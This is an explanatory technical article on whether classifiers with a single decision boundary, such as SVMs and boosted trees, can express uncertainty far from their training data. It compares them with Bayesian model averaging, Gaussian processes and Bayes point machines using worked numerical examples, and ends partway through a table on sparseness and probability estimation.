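# Can a classifier with a single decision boundary express uncertainty on inputs unlike its training data?

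## What the question asks

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might label an email "spam" or "not spam", or an image patch "pedestrian" or "background". The program works on a list of numbers, called features, that describe the input, so each input is a point in a feature space with one dimension per feature. A training procedure chooses the assignment rule from a family of candidate rules, called models, by fitting them to examples that people have labelled.

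The simplest useful example has one feature, x. The class A training examples fill the interval from 0 to 1, and the class B examples fill the interval from 2 to 3. Most two-class classifiers compute a real-valued score f(x) from the input and use its sign to choose the class. For instance, f(x) = 2x − 3 is negative for every A and positive for every B. The decision boundary is the set of points where the score is zero, here x = 1.5. With two features it would be a line or a curve, and with more features, a surface.

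Many applications need a probability as well as a class. The usual route is to pass the score through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any real number into the range from 0 to 1:

p(B | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f(x)))

This gives a probability of 0.5 on the boundary. At x = 2, the score is 1 and the probability of B is about 0.73. At x = 3, the score is 3 and the probability is about 0.95. The formula uses only the score, so two inputs with the same score get the same probability, even if one is surrounded by thousands of training examples and the other has none nearby.

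The classifier now receives an input at x = 100. The nearest training example, at x = 3, is 97 units away, roughly thirty times the width of the whole training range. Class B might extend that far, class A might reappear somewhere on the way, or the input might belong to neither. A person looking at the data couldn't tell which. The question is whether a single-boundary classifier can express this uncertainty in its output. Training such a classifier selects one model, and so one boundary, and discards the other models that fit the data about as well. Examples include support vector machines (SVMs), which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of either class, and boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees into one score.

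### Two kinds of unfamiliar input

An input is out of distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different distribution than the training data. In the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) traces the problem with such inputs to what he calls the closed set assumption. Training a model on cats and dogs, for example, amounts to assuming that the world contains nothing else. Inputs can violate this assumption in two ways that people often confuse, and arguments that work for one may not work for the other.

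The query at x = 100 is unfamiliar because it is far from the training data in feature space. An input can also be unfamiliar because its class was missing from the training set. Suppose the members of a third class, C, were left out of training and have feature values around 2.5. Such an input is close to the training data, and because x is the only feature, no function of x can distinguish it from a B with the same value, however many boundaries the classifier has.

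A classifier can confidently mislabel an input that looks nothing like its training classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier that has learned to separate trucks from cars and then receives a picture of a dog. It may label the dog a truck with high confidence if the features that separate cars from trucks happen to match some features of the dog. A dog and a truck look nothing alike to a person, but training on trucks and cars does not require a classifier to encode the difference. Distance from the training data therefore depends on the features the classifier has learned, and an input that looks unfamiliar to a person can fall in the middle of a familiar cluster.

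Researchers' terms don't exactly match this division. They call it semantic shift when new classes appear, and covariate shift when known classes change in appearance, for example through lighting or image quality. They also distinguish near from far OOD data. In *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on detecting OOD images, near-OOD datasets contain only new classes, while far-OOD datasets also differ in appearance. These labels describe datasets, so they don't guarantee that far-OOD inputs are farther from the training data in a particular classifier's feature space. The same paper counts a known class in a changed appearance as in distribution, because the classifier should still get it right. Roboticists tend to want uncertainty in these cases too. *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception* (2016), by Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues, includes both unseen classes and new views of known ones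 among the inputs that should produce high uncertainty, since the same parked car can look very different when the weather or time of day changes.

Their argument is mostly about distance, but they acknowledge that "in truth, we cannot" guarantee that unseen classes will lie far from the training data.

### Where uncertainty comes from

A probability near 0.5 can have two causes. One is that classes overlap or labels contain noise, which Malinin, Prokhorenkova and Ustimenko (2020), in *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles*, call data uncertainty. If A and B occurred equally often at x = 1.5, the correct probability there would be 0.5, and more examples would only confirm it. The other is knowledge uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which model is right and is expected where training data are sparse or absent. Much of the literature calls these aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.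 Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, trace the distinction to risk analysis and reliability engineering, and say it reached machine learning from there in the 2010s.

The usual measure of knowledge uncertainty is the spread, which is how much the plausible models' predictions for an input disagree. The plausible models are those in the chosen family that remain likely given the training data. When a model must fit the training data perfectly to count as plausible, the set of plausible models is called the version space. In the one-feature example, it includes every rule of the form "B above t, A below" with t between 1 and 2. A rule that also gives class B an upper limit u, and assigns everything beyond u to A, fits the same data equally well for any u above 3. Such rules count as plausible only if someone included them in the family.

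Whether more data reduces knowledge uncertainty depends on where the data come from. Textbooks often leave this out when they define knowledge uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. For the query at x = 100, a million more examples from the same two stretches would not help, while a single labelled example from nearby would help considerably. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) makes this point generally, separating uncertainty that shrinks with more samples of the same kind from uncertainty that shrinks only with data from elsewhere. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) would drop the two-way split altogether because researchers have given it too many meanings. The split is still useful for a question about discarded models, provided that knowledge uncertainty means only the spread.

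To compare classifiers one also needs a single number for how uncertain an output is. Grimmett and his co-authors use normalised entropy. For c classes with predicted probabilities p₁, …, p_c it is

H = −(p₁ log_c p₁ + p₂ log_c p₂ + … + p_c log_c p_c)

where the logarithm has base c, and a class with probability zero contributes nothing. The result is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when every class has the same share. With two classes, a 90/10 split gives 0.47, a 99/1 split gives 0.08, and a 99.9/0.1 split gives about 0.01. Normalised entropy measures the uncertainty in the final probabilities, whatever produced it. A 0.5 that comes from overlapping classes and a 0.5 that comes from disagreeing models both have entropy 1.

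### Accuracy, calibration and introspection

Roboticists have usually chosen classifiers by precision and recall. In pedestrian detection, precision is the share of reported pedestrians that are real, and recall is the share of real pedestrians that the classifier finds. Like accuracy, both count right and wrong answers but don't measure how confident the classifier was in the wrong ones. Grimmett and colleagues also want classifiers to have a property they call introspection, which means that their uncertainty is high when they are wrong and low when they are right.

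Expressing uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs is different from being calibrated. A classifier is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. It is overconfident when its stated probabilities are higher than the observed frequencies. Calibration is a property of a set of predictions and can't be checked on a single one, because measuring a frequency requires many cases.

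Suppose two classifiers each get 80 out of 100 inputs right. The first assigns a confidence of 0.8 to every answer. The second assigns 1.0 to 60 answers, all of them correct, and 0.5 to the other 40, of which 20 are correct. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second is useful for deciding when to ask for help, because all 20 of its mistakes are among the answers with confidence 0.5. Valdenegro-Toro lists the first case among the ways to cheat at calibration, since constant confidence equal to the accuracy is calibrated but carries no information about which answers are wrong. A miscalibrated classifier can also be useful for this decision. If the second classifier assigned 0.9 instead of 1.0 to its 60 safe answers, it would be underconfident but would separate them from the doubtful ones just as well.

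Calibration is also specific to the data used for it. A procedure that adjusts probabilities to match observed frequencies on data between 0 and 3 has no frequencies to match at x = 100. Valdenegro-Toro warns that good calibration on one dataset may not carry over to another, especially one far from the training distribution.

The researchers who proposed introspection concede that they find it hard to define a perfectly introspective classifier. They tentatively suggest a stricter version, in which the degree of uncertainty should indicate how often the classifier is wrong, but this is close to calibration. They also doubt that a classifier that is uncertain about everything deserves much credit. Such a classifier gives high uncertainty to its correct answers as well as its mistakes.

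For the narrower task of spotting OOD inputs, most researchers report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots detections against false alarms. Paplhám and colleagues explain it more simply as the probability that a detector ranks a random OOD input above a random familiar one. Suppose two familiar inputs get uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.4, and two OOD inputs get 0.3 and 0.9. There are four possible pairs of one familiar and one OOD input, and the OOD input has the higher uncertainty in three of them, so the AUROC is 75%. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

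AUROC depends only on how uncertainty scores rank inputs, so a badly calibrated classifier can still have a high AUROC, as *PredictaBoard* (2025) points out. A detector that gave every familiar input an uncertainty of 0.02 and every OOD input 0.03 would have an AUROC of 100%, but a robot programmed to stop at uncertainties above 0.5 would not stop for any OOD input.

### The argument in five premises

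Hugo Grimmett, Rudolph Triebel, Rohan Paul and Ingmar Posner of Oxford's Mobile Robotics Group first made the case against single-boundary classifiers in a 2013 conference paper, *Knowing When We Don't Know*. They start from the observation that robots routinely break machine learning's standard assumption that test inputs come from the same distribution as training inputs. A car that drives for years will encounter things that no training set contains. The 2016 paper extends the argument and adds experiments on decisions. The argument's premises are as follows.

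1. The training data leave many models plausible, and these models disagree more the farther an input lies from the data.
2. SVMs and boosting keep only one of these models.
3. A probability computed from that one model ignores the spread, and is therefore overconfident far from the data.
4. Averaging the predicted probabilities over all the plausible models, with more weight on the likelier ones, restores the missing uncertainty.
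5. That uncertainty leads to better decisions, and in particular to fewer catastrophic ones.

The first premise is easiest to picture with two features. Several straight lines at slightly different angles can pass through the gap between two clusters of points, A and B. The lines nearly coincide close to the clusters but spread apart farther out, so a distant query can lie on the A side of some and the B side of others. Averaging over the lines then gives a hedged answer for that query, whereas picking one line gives a definite answer.

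Boosting fits the second premise because a boosted classifier, even with hundreds of trees, adds their outputs into a single score with a single boundary. Each new tree corrects the errors of those before it.

The fifth premise rests on decision theory, in which a robot picks the action with the lowest expected loss. For a self-driving car, let a needless stop have a loss of 1 and a collision a loss of 1,000, and let p be the predicted probability that someone is in the road. Driving on has an expected loss of 1,000p and stopping has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the car should stop whenever p is above 1/1,001, or roughly 0.001. If there is a pedestrian and the classifier wrongly favours "clear", the mistake is harmless at p = 0.3, because the car still stops, but at p = 0.0001 the car drives on. Grimmett and colleagues add that adjusting the losses cannot fix this, because the losses affect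 the decision only after being weighted by the probabilities.

The five premises are not equally secure. The second describes how the algorithms work. The third draws a conclusion that needs more support than the first two give it. A probability that leaves out the spread carries no information about it, but whether that probability is near 1 or near 0.5 at x = 100 depends on the score there. A score that faded to zero away from the data would give 0.5 without any averaging. The fourth, which the authors state as a belief, holds only if the family contains models that disagree at the query. If every model gives the same confident answer, so does their average. The fifth is an empirical claim that the authors tested on driving images, and they later had to correct their evidence for it.

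## Averaging over plausible models

### The version space and the posterior

With only the rules "B above t, A below" in the family, the version space of the one-feature example is the set of thresholds t between 1 and 2. Averaging over these models requires a weight for each. Bayesian statistics starts with a prior, which is the weight p(m) that a model m has before anyone looks at the data D, and updates it with Bayes' rule:

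p(m | D) = p(D | m) p(m) / p(D)

The likelihood p(D | m) is the probability model m assigns to the training labels, and the constant p(D) makes the weights add up to 1. The updated weights form the posterior distribution. If a single mistake rules a model out, the likelihood is 1 inside the version space and 0 outside it, so the posterior is the prior restricted to the version space and rescaled. A flat prior over thresholds becomes a flat posterior between 1 and 2.

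Because real labels contain errors, a training mistake should count against a model without ruling it out. Herbrich, Graepel and Campbell (2001) allow for this in *Bayes Point Machines* with a noise setting β, under which a model gives its own predicted label a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−β)). At β = 2 this is 0.88, and each additional training mistake divides a model's weight by about 7.4. As β grows, models with any mistakes lose their weight and the posterior shrinks back to the version space. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) points out that the strict version space has no data uncertainty, because it assumes that one rule determines every label, so all the uncertainty is about which rule that is.

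The prediction that uses the whole posterior is

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, m) p(m | D) dm

Model averaging multiplies the probability each model gives to class y at input x by that model's weight, then adds up the results. A single-boundary classifier instead uses p(y | x, m̂), where m̂ is the one model that training selected. The two predictions match when nearly all the weight is on m̂, or when the plausible models agree about x.

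At x = 1.2, a fifth of the thresholds between 1 and 2 lie below the input, so the average gives B a probability of 0.2. The single rule with t = 1.5 gives only the label A. At x = 100, every plausible threshold lies below the input, so all the plausible rules give B and the average gives B a probability of 1.

Adding rules with an upper limit u, beyond which the class is A again, changes this. Suppose the prior puts half its weight on rules without an upper limit and spreads the other half evenly over limits from 3 to 103. All of these limits fit the data. At x = 13, a tenth of the limits lie below the input, so B has a probability of 0.95. The probability falls to 0.75 at x = 53 and about 0.52 at x = 100. Disagreement now grows with distance, as the first premise requires, but the prior alone determines how fast it grows. If the limits ran from 3 to 1,003 instead, B would still have a probability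 of 0.95 at x = 100, with the same training data.

So whether the first premise holds depends on the model family and the prior as much as on the data. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that, in general, a larger family means more knowledge uncertainty and takes more data to resolve it. Guénais, Vamvourellis and colleagues (2020), in *BaCOUn*, apply this to OOD inputs. The more expressive the family, the more its members' extrapolations differ where data are scarce.

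### The same average with opposite meanings

*Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) uses olives to illustrate the two causes of a probability near 0.5. Only about 60% of people agree that an olive is a fruit, because the concept has a fuzzy boundary. Someone who is shown an olive in a martini glass and told it is a "blicket" may also be 60% sure that an olive on a tree is a blicket, but they are unsure because they have seen only one example.

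The standard way to separate the two cases uses entropy:

H[p(y | x, D)] = E_m[ H[p(y | x, m)] ] + I[y; m | x, D]

The left side is the total uncertainty, the entropy of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the expected data uncertainty, which is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions, weighted by the posterior. The last term is the mutual information between the label and the model, which measures knowledge uncertainty. It is how much the entropy would fall, on average, if we learned which model was right. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) traces the formula to information theory of the 1960s and calls it standard for OOD detection and for active learning, in which a program chooses which examples people should label next.

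Take two equally weighted models and a two-class problem, and measure uncertainty with normalised entropy:

| Model 1, p(B) | Model 2, p(B) | Average | Total entropy | Expected data uncertainty | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

In the first row, both models give the two labels equal probability, so learning which model is right would not change the prediction. In the second row, the models give nearly all the probability to opposite labels, and one of them is badly wrong. A single labelled example at that input would move the odds between the models from 1:1 to 99:1.

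The average can even be closer to certainty for the judgement with less evidence behind it. Wang and colleagues ran the olive questions on a trained image model, using a method that produces a distribution of plausible probabilities for each question. The average was 57% for "fruit" and 91% for "blicket". Their measure of knowledge, which is higher when the distribution is narrower, was 2.3 for "fruit" and only 0.49 for "blicket".

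*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists several objections to mutual information, including that it does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance. Suppose the plausible models' probabilities for B are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which is one way to picture complete ignorance. The mutual information is then only 0.28, far below the 0.92 of the two opposed models. The paper instead measures the variance of the models' probabilities, which it says avoids these faults. But variance ranks these two cases in the same order, with 0.08 for the even spread and 0.24 for the opposed pair, so the force of the objection depends on what one means by complete ignorance. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) keeps mutual information because it works in practice, but notes that the two kinds of uncertainty often don't separate cleanly.

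### Gaussian process classification, step by step

The Gaussian process classifier is the main example of averaging in the argument from robotics. It averages over functions f(x), each of which gives a score to every possible input. *Bayesian Classification With Gaussian Processes* (Williams and Barber, 1998) gives a full Bayesian treatment, and *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification* (Nickisch and Rasmussen, 2008) compares later ways of doing the calculation.

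It begins with a prior over functions. Before any data arrive, the score at each input follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) centred on zero, and the scores at different inputs may be correlated. A function called the kernel sets how strongly. The common squared-exponential kernel is

k(x, x′) = σ_f² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

where σ_f² is the prior variance of the score and ℓ, the length scale, sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance. With ℓ = 1, inputs one unit apart have a correlation of 0.61 and inputs three units apart 0.01. For x = 3 and x = 100 it is about 10⁻²⁰⁴³.

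The training labels then give more weight to functions whose scores are positive at the B examples and negative at the A examples. Because the labels enter through a sigmoid, the resulting posterior is not Gaussian and has no exact formula, so practitioners approximate it with a Gaussian. Williams and Barber use Laplace's approximation, which centres the Gaussian on the posterior's peak. Nickisch and Rasmussen checked several methods against long sampling runs and recommend expectation propagation in almost all cases. Grimmett and colleagues used it for their Gaussian process classifiers.

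At a new input x*, the score then has a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance s²:

μ = k*ᵀ K⁻¹ m

s² = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ (K + W⁻¹)⁻¹ k*

Here k* lists the kernel values between x* and each training input, K holds the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, m now stands for the estimated scores at the training inputs, and W measures how tightly the labels constrain those scores. The mean is a weighted sum of the kernel values in k*. The variance is its prior value minus an amount that depends on how closely x* is related to the training data.

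The last step averages over the score, with N(f; μ, s²) standing for the bell curve just computed:

p(B | x*, D) = ∫ sigmoid(f) N(f; μ, s²) df

At x = 100, every entry in k* is practically zero, so the training data contribute nothing to either formula, leaving μ = 0 and s² = σ_f². A bell curve centred on zero gives the scores f and −f equal weight, and sigmoid(f) + sigmoid(−f) = 1, so the integral is 0.5 for any σ_f.

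Functions drawn from the posterior cross zero repeatedly away from the data, and each crossing is a decision boundary. About half of the functions are negative at x = 100. Guénais and colleagues give the same explanation for inputs with two features. Many of the boundaries in a Gaussian process posterior close around each class, much as the upper limit u did above. Some Bayesian neural networks in their comparison lacked such boundaries and stayed confident.

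### MacKay's formula

The integral through the sigmoid has no exact solution either, but it has a good approximation. MacKay (1992), in *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*, argued that a classifier's output should come from averaging over the posterior, and proposed a simple correction to the most probable model's output, which he called moderation:

p(B | x, D) ≈ sigmoid( μ / √(1 + πs²/8) )

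The sign of the mean score μ determines the class, and an ordinary sigmoid uses only μ. The variance s² measures how much the plausible models' scores differ at x. When s² is zero, the denominator is 1 and the formula reduces to the ordinary sigmoid. As s² grows, the denominator shrinks the score towards zero and moves the probability towards 0.5. The probability never crosses 0.5, so moderation changes the confidence but not the label. The factor π/8 comes from replacing the sigmoid with the cumulative Gaussian, a similar S-shaped curve for which the integral can be solved exactly. The factor gives the two curves the same slope at zero.

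The formula also gives the spread needed to offset a large score. The linear score f(x) = 2x − 3 is 197 at x = 100. The plausible models' scores there would need a standard deviation of about 314 to bring the probability down to 0.73, its value at x = 2. Moderation prevents extreme probabilities on distant inputs only if the spread grows roughly as fast as the score.

In a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel, the score itself approaches zero far from the training data. The following table shows this for one A example at 0.5 and one B example at 2.5, using ℓ = 1, σ_f² = 9 and Laplace's approximation. The fourth column is the sigmoid of the mean score, and the last column is calculated with MacKay's formula.

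| Input x | Mean score μ | Variance s² | p(B) from the mean score alone | p(B) after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.46 | 3.8 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 3.5 | 1.01 | 7.1 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 4.5 | 0.23 | 8.9 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Averaging lowers confidence most at short and middle distances. At x = 100 it doesn't change the probability, because the mean score has fallen to zero and a single function equal to the mean would also give 0.5. This weakens the Gaussian process as evidence for the fourth premise, since its return to 0.5 far away depends on the kernel and would happen without averaging. At that distance, averaging adds the variance of 9, which shows that the 0.5 comes from disagreement among the plausible functions. The mean score alone can't show this, because it would also be zero if every plausible function were zero there.

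The return to 0.5 also depends on the length scale ℓ and the prior mean. "Far" means many length scales away, and training normally estimates ℓ from the data. With ℓ = 100, the scores at x = 3 and x = 100 would have a correlation of 0.62, and the classifier would treat the query as a fairly close neighbour. Far from the data, a Gaussian process with this kernel returns to its prior, which gives 0.5 when the prior mean is zero. The prior mean is zero when the two classes are equally common and the designer has no reason to favour either. If A were more common and the prior mean were −2.2, the prediction at x = 100 would settle at about 0.26 with the same σ_f².

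### Approximating the average with a few models

For most families, including neural networks and trees, nobody can compute the integral over all models. The usual substitute is to collect M models and average their predictions:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/M) Σ p(y | x, mᵢ)

The same M models also give an estimate of the mutual information, as the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. The methods differ in how they obtain the models.

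Sampling methods target the posterior directly. Markov chain Monte Carlo takes a long random walk through the space of models, designed so that the time it spends in any region is proportional to the region's posterior weight. Williams and Barber also use it to average over settings such as the length scale ℓ, so that uncertainty about ℓ adds to the uncertainty of the predictions. The walk matches the posterior weights only in the long run, which can take a lot of computation.

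Bootstrap ensembles instead train each model on a different random sample of the training set, drawn with repeats allowed, so each model misses some of the original examples. A random forest does this with decision trees and also restricts the features available to each tree. Grimmett and colleagues used 500 trees and took the fraction that chose a class as that class's probability. They place random forests between the single model and the full average, and compare the trees to equally weighted samples from the version space. The comparison is loose because a tree can mislabel training examples missing from its own sample, which would put it outside the version space.

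A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks with the same design, trained separately from different random starting weights. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) ranks deep ensembles among the best methods for estimating uncertainty, but notes complaints about their memory use and thin theoretical basis. Different starting weights can lead to different solutions, but nothing guarantees that training finds each kind of solution in proportion to its posterior probability, as the integral requires. Malinin and colleagues say the same of one of their ensembles of boosted trees, which varies only the random subsets of data used in training.

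Small ensembles can also miss a prediction that only a small share of plausible models make. If models with 5% of the posterior weight put a query in class A, five independent draws from the posterior will include none of them 77% of the time, and the ensemble will show no disagreement. A few models can still be enough to show the general pattern. In a two-cluster example in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), small ensembles roughly separated data uncertainty, where the clusters overlapped, from knowledge uncertainty, where data were sparser.

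### The Bayes point machine

Averaging also takes more computation at prediction time, because every model has to process every new input. Herbrich and colleagues looked for the single classifier that best reproduces the combined decision of all the plausible ones. In general, no member of the family matches that decision on every input. The member that comes closest is called the Bayes point, and the Bayes point machine is a method for estimating it.

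The method works on linear classifiers, after a kernel has mapped the inputs to a space where straight boundaries can be flexible enough. Each classifier is a list of weights scaled to length 1, so the candidates lie on the surface of a sphere. Every training example cuts the sphere in two, with the classifiers that label it correctly on one side. The region left after all the cuts is the version space. When the training inputs all have the same length, the SVM solution is the centre of the largest ball that fits inside this region. The Bayes point machine instead uses the region's centre of mass, which is close to the Bayes point under certain assumptions about the data.

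To find the centre of mass, the researchers bounced an imaginary billiard ball around the version space and averaged its path. For larger problems, they trained a perceptron, a simple linear classifier, on the examples in different random orders and averaged the results.

The SVM solution and the centre of mass nearly coincide when the version space is compact, but they can be far apart when it is long and lopsided. In two artificial problems with ten training examples each, moving from the SVM solution to the centre of mass cut the error from 15.1% to 8.0% for a lopsided version space, but only from 6.1% to 6.0% for a regular one. The Bayes point machine had a lower error than the SVM on six of seven benchmark datasets, although its advantage shrank when both methods were allowed to misclassify some training examples.

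These gains are in label accuracy. The method loses the spread of the version space by replacing it with its centre, which is t = 1.5 in the one-feature example. At x = 1.6, 60% of the plausible thresholds give class B, and at x = 1.95, 95% do, but the rule at t = 1.5 gives B at both points.

The Bayes point does have a score, and an experiment on the MNIST benchmark of handwritten digits showed that this score carries some information about confidence. The method mislabelled 1.46% of the test images. When it could reject up to a tenth of them, starting with the lowest scores, the error on the rest fell to 0.1%. But the test images were ordinary digits like those in its training data, so the experiment did not test unfamiliar inputs.

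The Bayes point averages the plausible models before converting any score to a probability, so its score can hide disagreement between them. Suppose two models give an input scores of 9 and −1. Their average is 4, which a sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.98, the same result as if both models had given 4. Converting each score to a probability before averaging gives 0.63 for the first pair and 0.98 for the second.

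## Support vector machines far from their training data

An SVM trained on the data in the one-feature example would learn the score f(x) = 2x − 3. An SVM uses the separating threshold with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. Here the threshold is 1.5, and the margin is 0.5 on each side.

In general, SVM training looks for weights w and a bias w₀ that define a score f(x) = w·x + w₀. It minimises ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i, where the label yᵢ is +1 for class B and −1 for class A. B examples must therefore score 1 or above, and A examples −1 or below. The length of w is the steepness of the score. A gentler slope puts the points where the score is −1 and 1 farther apart, so the smallest w gives the widest margin. In the example, the score must rise from −1 at x = 1 to 1 at x = 2, so the slope is 2 and the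 bias is −3.

When the classes overlap, no straight boundary can satisfy every condition. The usual SVM therefore allows violations at a price C and minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

The second term is the hinge loss. It is zero for an example on the correct side of the boundary whose score has an absolute value of at least 1. For all other examples, it increases linearly as the score moves toward the wrong side.

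The same solution also has a form that works for curved boundaries:

f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + w₀

Here k is a kernel, the same kind of similarity function that a Gaussian process uses, and αᵢ is the weight of training example i. Examples beyond the margin have zero weight, so the score depends only on the others, which are called support vectors. In the one-feature example, the support vectors are the A at x = 1 and the B at x = 2, each with a weight of 2. With the linear kernel k(x, x′) = xx′, the score is 2·2x − 2·1x − 3, which is 2x − 3 again. Deleting every other training example, or adding a million more inside the two intervals, would not change the score anywhere. The premise that an SVM keeps one model and discards the rest is therefore correct, and the score also does not show how much training data there was.

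### From a score to a probability

The SVM score is not a probability. Platt (1999) proposed to train the SVM first and then fit a sigmoid to its scores:

p(B | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(a f(x) + b))

The fit chooses the values of a and b (capitals in most papers) that make the labels of a held-out set most likely. Normally a is negative, so a higher score means a higher probability of B. The fit needs held-out examples because training pushes the scores of its own examples towards 1 and −1 or beyond, which would make the classes look better separated than they are. *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, by Lin, Lin and Weng, later gave an algorithm for the fit that is sure to converge and avoids numerical problems. Grimmett and colleagues, who used software that includes this algorithm, object that the sigmoid receives only the score of the selected boundary: "No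 other feasible solutions are considered."

In the one-feature example, the held-out scores run from −3 at x = 0 to 3 at x = 3, so the fitted curve is an extrapolation for scores outside that range. As long as a is negative, an input with a higher score gets a higher probability of B. The probability at x = 100 therefore depends mostly on the score there, which depends on the kernel.

### With a linear kernel, confidence grows with distance

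The linear score at x = 100 is 197. With a = −1 and b = 0, which gives the ordinary sigmoid, class A gets a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁶. Standard computer arithmetic rounds the probability of class B to exactly 1.

A flatter sigmoid doesn't solve the problem. To bring the probability at x = 100 down to 0.73, a would have to be about −0.005, and then a B example at x = 3 would get only 0.504. No increasing function of the score can give the distant query a probability near 0.5 and also give the B training examples on the same side probabilities near 1.

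With two features, an input can be far from the training data and still get a probability of 0.5, because the score does not change along the boundary. Suppose the boundary runs straight up between two clusters and the score changes by 2 per unit of distance from it. The SVM then gives probabilities between 0.27 and 0.73 only within half a unit of the boundary. This strip is one unit wide both between the clusters and a hundred units above them.

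If the plausible lines can tilt by ten degrees either way around a point in the gap, they cover a band about 35 units wide at that height. For an input ten units to the side of the SVM's line, some plausible lines give class A and others give class B, but the SVM's score is 20 and its probability differs from 1 by about two parts in a billion. This is the overconfidence expected from the argument from robotics, since the region where plausible lines disagree widens with distance from the training data, while the region where the SVM gives intermediate probabilities does not.

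### With a squared-exponential kernel, every distant input gets the same answer

SVM users usually call the squared-exponential kernel the radial basis function or RBF kernel, and leave out the factor σ_f². Far from the data, its value is practically zero for every support vector. All the terms of the sum vanish and only the bias is left:

f(x) → w₀, so p(B | x) → 1 / (1 + exp(a w₀ + b))

This limit follows mathematically from the two formulas, not from measurement. It is the same whichever direction the query lies in, so an input far beyond the A examples gets the same probability as one far beyond the B examples.

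The next table gives calculated results at x = 100 with a = −2 and b = 0. The first row uses the full one-feature data. The second and last rows use an SVM trained on one A at 0.5 and one B at 2.5 without margin violations. The rows between them assume a bias.

| Kernel | Bias w₀ | Score at x = 100 | p(B) | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −3 | 197 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Squared-exponential, ℓ = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
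| Squared-exponential, ℓ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Squared-exponential, ℓ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Squared-exponential, ℓ = 100 | 0 | 61 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

With balanced classes and a short length scale, the SVM gives a probability of 0.5 at x = 100, as the Gaussian process did, but without any averaging. So a probability computed from one model need not be overconfident far from the data. Whether it is depends on the kernel, the length scale and the bias.

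The last row shows how much the length scale ℓ matters. Users normally choose ℓ by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts held-out parts of the training data. Those data cover only a small region, and a very long length scale may predict them well. At ℓ = 100, the squared-exponential SVM looks almost linear near its data, but its score reaches 61 at x = 100 and does not fall back to zero until about x = 500.

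The bias depends on how common the classes are, among other things. Suppose the training examples lie many length scales apart and training permits no violations. Every example is then a support vector, and solving the equations gives

w₀ = (n_B − n_A) / (n_B + n_A)

where n_A and n_B count the examples of each class. Three times as many Bs as As gives a bias of 0.5. Real data are more crowded than this, and the fitted a and b also shift the final constant, but the idealised case shows what kind of number it is. It leans towards the commoner class, as a Gaussian process with a non-zero prior mean does. That may be a sensible default if distant inputs contain the two classes in the same proportions as the training set, although the training set can't tell anyone whether they do.

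An SVM of this type can therefore look suitably uncertain at x = 100 even if the plausible models all agree there, because its output doesn't depend on how much they disagree. It can also fail to look uncertain. With a bias of 1, the distant query gets the same score as a B example on the edge of the margin, so no threshold on the SVM's output can accept one and reject the other. Some open-set variants of the SVM use the kernel's decay with distance to reject inputs from unknown classes.

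Neither limit predicts much about an unseen class that lies close to the training data, so this case has to be tested. Grimmett and colleagues measured the entropies of both kinds of SVM on road signs missing from the training set.

### Sparse solutions and the loss of probabilities

Platt added the sigmoid after training to keep the SVM sparse, meaning that few training examples have a non-zero weight. These examples are the support vectors, and each prediction requires a kernel calculation for every one of them. A kernel classifier trained to output probabilities from the start would give nearly all its training examples a non-zero weight, so its predictions would take more computation.

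Bartlett and Tewari (2007), in *Sparseness vs Estimating Conditional Probabilities*, proved that this trade-off is unavoidable for a broad class of loss functions. Consider a place where a share η of the inputs belong to class B. For a score t between −1 and 1, the average hinge loss there is

η(1 − t) + (1 − η)(1 + t) = 1 + (1 − 2η)t

This is a straight line in t, so its lowest point is at one end. The best score is 1 when η is above 0.5 and −1 when it is below. As the training set grows, the SVM's score approaches this best value if the kernel is flexible enough and the penalty on large weights shrinks slowly enough. A place where 51% of inputs are Bs and a place where 95% are Bs then end up with the same score, so any sigmoid applied to the score gives them the same probability.

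Squaring the hinge loss changes the best score to t = 2η − 1, from which η is easy to calculate, but it also makes every example in a noisy region a support vector. Bartlett and Tewari also analysed mixtures of the two losses, including one that is one third squared and two thirds plain hinge loss. The last column shows the results of their formulas for data in which the more common class has a 90% share everywhere.

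| Loss | Values of η that the score can reveal | Share of training examples that become support vectors |
|---|---|---|
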